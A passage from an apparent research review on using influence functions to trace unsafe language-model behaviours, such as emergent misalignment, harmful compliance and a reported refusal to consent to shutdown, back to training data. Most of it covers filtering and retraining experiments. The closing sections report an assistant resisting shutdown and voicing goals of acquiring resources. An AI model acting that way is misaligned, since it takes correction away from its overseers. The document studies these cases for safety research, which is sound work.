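When retraining is too expensive and the sources are unknown, researchers often compare methods with each other. In the evidence above, methods sometimes agreed closely on wrong answers and sometimes disagreed widely with no loss of accuracy.

In Li and colleagues' experiments on Mistral, LiSSA and the plain gradient product gave practically identical results. When 8 per cent of the data was harmful, both methods ranked a harmless example first in 79 per cent of cases. The agreement between the two methods shows only that LiSSA's curvature correction had no effect.

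Sindlinger and colleagues found the opposite in a small comparison of ways to apply K-FAC. One scheme's rankings had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the others, but its precision was within 6 percentage points of the best scheme's on every construction. The correlations compared the order of all the sentences containing the construction, hundreds of which may have nearly equal scores. Small errors can reorder such sentences without pushing them out of the top ten.

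Methods can also agree because they share a confound. Any method that compares gradients could be sensitive to answer format, as Kim and colleagues found. If the known sources in a test share the query's format, several methods will agree on them and appear to have traced the content, even if they only matched the format. CATT tests for this by adding distractors that use the query's format but are about something else. Nearly all the standard gradient scores failed with these distractors present.

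Even when full retraining is not possible, a short fine-tuning run can plant a few invented facts, along with decoy texts that imitate the query. The result applies directly only to the planted facts, but a method that cannot tell them from their decoys is unlikely to do better on a real behaviour whose sources are unknown.

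## Drawing safety conclusions from influence estimates

Suppose an investigator has ranked training examples by their influence on an unsafe behaviour and has read the top of the list. The investigator might draw one of four conclusions:

- Relevance: these examples encourage the behaviour.
- Removal: training without them would reduce it.
- Absence: nothing in the training data explains it.
- Imitation: the model is copying something it has read and is not pursuing a goal.

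The same list can be good evidence for relevance and almost no evidence for imitation, because the four conclusions depend on different assumptions.

### Five premises between a score and a conclusion

The argument from a score to a conclusion uses some or all of these premises:

1. The query captures the behaviour. Its gradient must reflect the behaviour itself and not the wording of one answer. Kowal and colleagues warn that attribution from single test examples can bias the results.
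2. The score approximates the intended counterfactual. If the investigator wants to know what retraining would do, a score that only tracks the PBRF may not help.
3. The ranking survives the approximations. After label sampling, damping and compression, the important examples must still be near the top.
4. Small effects extend to groups. The formula describes a tiny change in the weight of one example, but a real intervention deletes hundreds or thousands.
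5. The searched pool contains the causes. Nobody can find an example that they did not score.

| Premise | Relevance | Removal | Absence | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The query captures the behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The score approximates the counterfactual | Only its sign | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The ranking survives the approximations | At the top | At the top | Throughout | Throughout |
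| Small effects extend to groups | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The pool contains the causes | No | Most of them | All of them | All of them |

Conclusions about absence depend on the premise about groups because thousands of examples with tiny influence scores could together produce a behaviour. Conclusions about imitation also depend on an assumption not listed in the table, that different documents would rank highest by influence if the model had a goal of its own.

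Retraining without the selected examples can replace most of the argument that removing them would reduce a behaviour. If the behaviour falls, and falls less after retraining without random examples, it no longer matters how accurate the influence scores were. If the experiment fails, however, one cannot tell from the result alone which premise was false.

### Relevance needs a control without a query

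A score can pick out the examples that caused a behaviour far better than chance and still contain no information about the behaviour. Nautiyal found this in the reinforcement learning experiments with the planted word "QZXBT". The training method, GRPO, sampled four answers to each prompt and rewarded each answer relative to the other three. Early in training, some of the answers that contained the planted word received a large bonus. In a closely matched earlier set-up, training without such answers lowered the share of test prompts that produced the word by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of random answers changed nothing.

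Nautiyal's evaluation tool, BehaviorTrace, ranked the sampled answers by several gradient scores and counted how many of the top ones had received the bonus. Cosine similarity with the gradient of the planted word had a precision of 38 to 42 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for chance. But ranking by gradient length, without a query, had a precision of 39 to 42 per cent. This ranking matched or beat the best targeted score in two of the three runs.

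This happened because, in GRPO, a group in which all four answers earn the same reward adds nothing to the gradient. The bonus made rewards differ within groups, so the training steps that contained it tended to have large gradients. The scores identified the steps in which the model learned something. Within those steps, no method did noticeably better than a random order, and none could have done much better, because all the answers in a step shared a single gradient.

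Closely matched examples give a more convincing test. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used 6,000 coding examples with security flaws and 6,000 similar ones without. Fine-tuning on the insecure code causes emergent misalignment, and the researchers used the fine-tuned models' harmful answers to other questions as queries. They scored the examples by comparing gradients from the last four blocks of the network, deliberately leaving out the curvature matrix. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 60.4 per cent of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5 per cent of the time for a Mistral model. Differences in topic or format are unlikely to explain this, because both sets consist of similar code. The Mistral result is good evidence that the insecure examples are relevant as a group, but the Qwen score would be a poor guide to any single example.

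### Removing the examples with the highest scores

The clearest success for influence functions comes from Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which also caused emergent misalignment. To build the query, they sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its alignment score was from the average for that question, so the query contrasted aligned and misaligned answers. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times with different random seeds.

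| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20% according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing examples from opposite ends of the influence ranking moved the misalignment rate in opposite directions, and by more than removing examples according to their ranking by WildGuard, a classifier that rates the harmfulness of a text. The middle of the influence ranking was informative too. When Paulo and colleagues trained on one tenth of the data at a time, the more influential tenths generally produced more misalignment. EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient cosine similarity, so most of the success did not depend on the curvature matrix.

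Removing the most influential fifth of the examples still left about nine tenths of the misalignment. Training on a random 5 per cent of the data produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. If the effects of the examples added up, the 5 per cent sample should have produced about a twentieth of the increase. Extrapolating from small effects to groups therefore gives badly wrong magnitudes here, although the ranking remains useful.

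Part of the ranking may also reflect how strongly an example teaches bad advice in general. Training on the least influential fifth lowered the rate of bad advice within the original topic from about 95 per cent to just under 80. The scores also don't carry over well to other models. Rankings from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, but correlations between models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from another model generally had a smaller effect.

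Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), first published as *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, studies a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted, unlike the bad advice that Paulo and colleagues planted. The developers of OLMo 2 7B trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the accepted answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Afterwards, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only if the prompt also contained an instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

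The researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, collected 150 prompts that showed this change. They averaged the difference between the activations for the harmful answer and those for the refusal, then looked for training pairs in which the accepted and rejected answers differed in the same direction. In many of the top pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeating the DPO training reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 per cent, and swapping their labels instead reduced it by 78 per cent.

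At that removal size, the activation-based method did better than both a language model that rated toxicity and LESS, a gradient-based method. LESS is a different method from EK-FAC. It compared gradients from a small adapter trained on 5 per cent of the data, after compressing the gradients to 8,192 numbers. At the smallest removal size, LESS and the toxicity ratings did better than the activation-based method, so the ranking of the methods depends on the amount of data removed.

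Gradient-based filtering can also work on a large data set. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20 per cent of Tulu 3's 939,343 fine-tuning examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered the success rate of GCG, an automated method for getting a model to comply with harmful requests, by up to 22 per cent. Filtering with a language model as judge was less effective.

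### Deleting an example and rewriting it

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found that high-scoring examples can be poor targets for deletion but good targets for rewriting. They studied how four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters learn to decline unanswerable questions. They scored the fine-tuning examples using EK-FAC with 300 queries and selected the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote the responses while keeping the instructions, and retrained each model with the data in the same order.

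Deleting or doubling examples had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses to encourage or discourage declining moved the behaviour in the intended direction, considerably more than rewriting random examples did.

A smaller experiment with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on refusing harmful requests had similar results. The table gives scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and higher scores mean a safer model. The model trained on the unchanged data scored 0.841.

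| Intervention | Examples predicted to strengthen refusal | Examples predicted to weaken refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of examples predicted to strengthen refusal lowered the score, and doubling the weight of those predicted to weaken refusal raised it. Deleting random examples lowered the score more than deleting those predicted to strengthen refusal. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they do not support the predictions. The rewriting results vary as well. On a set of jailbreak prompts, rewriting the examples predicted to strengthen refusal so that they discouraged it lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334. Rewriting random examples the same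 way lowered it to 0.346, so choosing examples by their predicted influence made little difference on those prompts.

Rewriting a training example can have a large effect even when deleting it has little, because rewriting replaces one training gradient with another. Suppose the original response pushes the model towards refusal by 0.2 units and the rewritten response pushes it away by 5. Deleting the example changes the total push by 0.2, which is all the influence score estimates, but rewriting it changes the total by 5.2.

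Luo and colleagues found that examples from both ends of the ranking were more closely associated with unanswerable questions than the training data as a whole. These examples may contain instructions where the model's response matters for the behaviour, even though the existing responses taught the model little. Rewriting the responses therefore gives evidence that the examples are relevant to the behaviour. The researchers point out that it does not test the counterfactual that the formula describes. The deletion results are also evidence against using these scores to predict the effect of removing examples.

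### Behaviours that filtering did not remove

In a July 2026 report on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee describe a broader failure. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 documents and studied seven behaviours that became more common, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the documents with four kinds of method:

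- EK-FAC
- linear probes trained on activations
- the change in a document's activations during fine-tuning
- a language model that read and rated each document

They then removed the top 10 or 25 per cent of documents and retrained. For most behaviours, no method did better than removing random documents, and some did worse. Refusal of harmful requests was the main exception.

Bad rankings do not seem to be the only cause of the failure. About 0.2 per cent of the documents contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings", but removing 10 per cent of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Rosser and Lee also removed all the markers for bold type from the training data, which requires no ranking, and the model still used bold in as many answers as before. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the behaviours, though some less strongly,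 and it did not increase refusal. Refusal returned when they added the documents that the probe or the language model had rated most relevant to it.

Their best guess is that most of these behaviours already existed in the partly trained model as parts of an assistant persona, and that almost any assistant-like training data brings them out. If so, the fine-tuning data can trigger a behaviour even though no particular document is necessary for it.

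They also tested the methods on a behaviour with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, ranked all of them, removed half and retrained.

| Method used to choose the 6,000 removed examples | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
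| Activation change | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model | 97.3% | 0% |

The difference between EK-FAC and random removal is 1.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. With 800 answers per model, the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, even without counting variation between training runs. EK-FAC removed more of the bad advice than the activation method did but left twice as much misalignment, so the share of bad examples a method finds does not reliably predict how much removing them will reduce misalignment.

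### Why these results can all be true

The number of examples that can produce a behaviour probably differed between the experiments. Suppose that a behaviour appears whenever the combined contribution of the training documents exceeds 1 unit. If 25,000 documents contribute 0.001 units each, the total is 25. Deleting any quarter of them leaves almost 19, so the behaviour would remain even if the ranking were perfect. If only 500 documents contribute, with 0.004 units each, the total is 2, and a filter that removes 400 of them leaves 0.4, which is too little to produce the behaviour. Refusal in Rosser and Lee's experiment resembles the second case, and most of the other behaviours resemble the first.

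Their control experiment helps to distinguish this explanation from bad rankings. Removing data selected by the language model's ratings completely eliminated misalignment that had a known, concentrated cause. The same method failed on the broad behaviours, which suggests that they had no concentrated cause in the fine-tuning data. EK-FAC was weak even on the known cause, where the misalignment could clearly be removed, so the fault in that case lay with its query, its ranking or the counterfactual it approximates.

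Some of the disagreement comes from the size of the experiments. Paulo and colleagues removed 20 per cent of the data and found a drop of 5 percentage points. If the effect were proportional to the amount removed, deleting 2.5 per cent, as Luo and colleagues did, would lower the rate by about 0.6 points, too little to notice in most experiments. Rosser and Lee removed enough data but scored only 100 answers per behaviour. With samples of that size, the difference between two rates near 45 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points, so they could have missed a 5-point drop.

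An investigator who wants to reduce a behaviour should compare removing the most influential fifth of the data with removing a random fifth, rather than the least influential fifth. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, the rates differed by only 5 points in the first comparison and by 15 in the second.

Two results are harder to reconcile. Luo and colleagues changed behaviour substantially by rewriting 2.5 per cent of the responses, while Rosser and Lee removed every bold marker and saw no change. It may be easier to train a model to decline requests than to remove a formatting habit it acquired in earlier training, but nobody has tested both on the same model.

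### A rare cause among a million examples

Most of the experiments above involved hundreds or thousands of relevant examples. A safety investigator may be looking for far fewer, in which case most of the top-ranked examples will be false leads even if the score is good.

Suppose that 100 of a million training examples cause a behaviour, and that a random one of these causes outscores a random other example 86.5 per cent of the time, as the insecure code did for the Mistral model. If both groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, the causes score 1.56 standard deviations higher on average. An example must score about 3.09 standard deviations above the average of the other examples to reach the top 1,000. That threshold is 1.53 standard deviations above the average of the causes, and 6.3 per cent of the causes exceed it. The top 1,000 will therefore contain about 6 causes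 and 994 other examples.

The score is still useful, because a random sample of 1,000 examples would contain only 0.1 causes on average. But the balanced test is a misleading guide to what the list will contain, because with 6,000 causes among 12,000 examples, the same score would put about 970 causes in the top 1,000. The next table repeats the rare-cause calculation for other levels of accuracy.

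| Chance that a cause outscores another example | Causes in the top 1,000 | False leads in the top 1,000 | Causes in the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.4% | 0.3 | 999.7 | 32 |
| 86.5% | 6 | 994 | 76 |
| 99% | 57 | 943 | 99 |

An investigator can filter out causes without recognising them, but the filter still has to remove enough of them. At 86.5 per cent, removing the top fifth would delete 200,000 examples, including 76 of the 100 causes, and the remaining 24 might be enough to produce the behaviour.

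Grosse and colleagues found that the highest influence scores roughly follow a power law, which has many more extreme values than a normal distribution. If unrelated examples account for most of those extremes, there will be even more false leads than in the table.

### When a search finds nothing

The same calculation limits what an investigator can infer from a list with no plausible cause in it. If only 10 examples cause the behaviour, each has a 93.7 per cent chance of falling outside the top 1,000 with the Mistral-level score, so the chance that all 10 do is 0.937¹⁰, or 52 per cent. Earlier tests with known sources also found that documents stating a fact are often missing from the highest-ranked results.

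An example on the list may weaken safety without looking unsafe. The examples that Reddy and colleagues removed from Tulu 3 included failed tool calls and arithmetic word problems, which a reader looking for unsafe content would probably have passed over. Removing the whole set improved safety, but the researchers do not show that these particular kinds of example had weakened it.

Influence searches may miss the most influential sequences because they cover only part of the pretraining data. For most of their queries, Grosse and colleagues scored at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens, a fraction of the full corpus. For some queries, including the one about shutdown, the power law they fitted to the highest scores has infinite variance. If that power law held beyond the sequences they searched, a search ten times as large would be expected to more than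 triple the top score.

Influence can also be spread too widely across the training data for a search to find it. An influence of 1 means that adding a copy of a sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plotted the distribution of influence for eight queries. No sequence reached 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from the combined contributions of many examples.

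Finally, a document may have affected training in a way that the local formula cannot represent. Grosse and colleagues measured the influence of sentences stating an invented fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Influence was consistently high when the description came before the name. It was much lower when the name came first, and deleting the description from those sentences made no difference. The model may still learn from the reversed sentences during training, since the scores describe only small changes around the finished model. Approximations can also miss effects, as when truncation drops a rare token from a sensitivity estimate.

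A failed search can therefore support the claim that the searched data contain no concentrated cause of a kind the method can find, but not the claim that the behaviour arose without any cause in the data. Rosser and Lee found that training on coding problems alone brought out most of the behaviours they studied, and they learned more about where those behaviours came from through this result than from any of their rankings.

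### The shutdown query: imitation or a goal?

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to investigate why an AI assistant had objected to being shut down. When a user said that an experiment was over and asked for its consent, the assistant refused, saying that it enjoyed "living and learning" and wanted to continue for as long as possible. The refusal was a problem of training data and role-play if the assistant was imitating stories. But if it had worked out that shutdown would prevent it from achieving something, it might also have resisted in situations that no story describes.

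For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequences were mostly science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living thing and often wants to survive. The sequence ranked after the novel with the spaceship's computer describes a man close to death in the desert. Another highly ranked text was a dialogue between the parts of a chronically ill person's body. These passages share a theme with the answer but almost no wording. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top sequences merely repeated phrases such as "continue existing", in articles about church history and Israeli politics.

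Grosse and colleagues argued that if the answer had come from planning, one might expect training sequences about complex plans to rank among the most influential. They found none, nor did they find sentences nearly identical to the answer. The simplest explanation was that the model imitated its training data at an abstract level. They called this weak evidence against planning, and noted that a model could have learned to plan from a great many examples, none of them influential enough to rank near the top.

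The evidence is weak mainly because imitation and a goal of surviving predict similar lists of influential training texts. The query was the log-probability of one text, so its gradient reflects everything that makes those words likely. A model with a goal of surviving would still have to learn how an AI pleads for its life, and science fiction is an obvious source. Suppose that such a list has a 90 per cent chance of appearing if the model is imitating and a 60 per cent chance if it is pursuing a goal. Seeing the list then multiplies the odds of imitation by only 1.5, which raises a prior probability of 50 per cent to 60 per cent.

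The content of a training document doesn't show how the model uses it either. In a related query, the assistant said that its goal was to become superintelligent and acquire resources. An influential passage for that query explained that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch. A model could learn from this passage to write like such a robot or to apply the same reasoning to its own situation. It could also do both by playing a character that plans.

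Several of the five premises are doubtful as well. Grosse and colleagues analysed pretrained models that were smaller than the assistant that gave the answer. They note that their results concern how the model became able to produce the response before fine-tuning, not why the finished assistant gave it. Their search did not cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which reward a model for achieving things. The scores also leave out attention weights and the formation of complex circuits, on which planning might depend. The researchers omitted sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They did not know whether such sequences were errors or real influences.

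Much of the case for imitation therefore came from what people already believed about language models in 2023, when Grosse and colleagues considered sophisticated planning rather implausible. An investigator who finds a similar list for a present-day agent cannot rely on the same assumption, because such agents can carry out long plans.

### Checks for each conclusion

| Conclusion | Repeated samples | Other damping values | Controls | Retraining |
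|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | New answers for the query and new labels for the curvature matrix | The same examples should stay near the top | Random examples, gradient length, keyword search | Not required |
| Removal | As for relevance, plus many answers from each retrained model | Useful for choosing the examples | Random removal of the same size | Required, with several seeds |
| Absence | Enough to make the ranking stable | Required, including weak damping | Planted examples as rare as the suspected cause | Required, on separate parts of the data |
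| Imitation | As for absence | As for absence | Models known to imitate and models known to pursue a goal | Required, without the supposed sources |

The control for relevance that uses only gradient length takes almost no extra work and would have exposed the problem in Nautiyal's experiment. Checking fresh samples matters most when the query comes from a few answers. If a new set of answers puts different documents at the top, the investigator should average more answers before drawing conclusions from the list.

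When testing the removal of training data, the number of training runs determines how small an effect one can detect. If the misalignment rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, noise could hide a 5-point drop when only one run is compared with another. With 12 runs on each side, the difference in mean rates has a standard error of about 2 points. One also needs to check that the retrained model still works. In one of Rosser and Lee's experiments, filtering seemed to stop the model from mentioning ethical frameworks, but the fine-tuning had gone badly and had hardly changed the model's other behaviours either.

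To support a conclusion that a suspected cause is absent, the planted examples should be as rare as that cause and as unlike the query. If the method recovers few of them, an empty list is weak evidence of absence. The settings tested should include weak damping, because strong damping can hide influence in flat directions. Retraining on one kind of data at a time can then reveal a cause that is too widely spread for any ranking to isolate.

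Even retraining can't establish that a model is only imitating its training data. If the assistant stopped objecting to shutdown after training without stories about machines that want to live, the stories were necessary for the objection, but they could have given the model either a script or a goal. Telling these apart also requires a test where they predict different actions, for example an ordinary task that gives the model an unannounced chance to avoid shutdown, with nothing in the prompt that resembles science fiction. A model that wants to keep running should have a reason to take that chance, while one that only follows the script should have no particular reason to.
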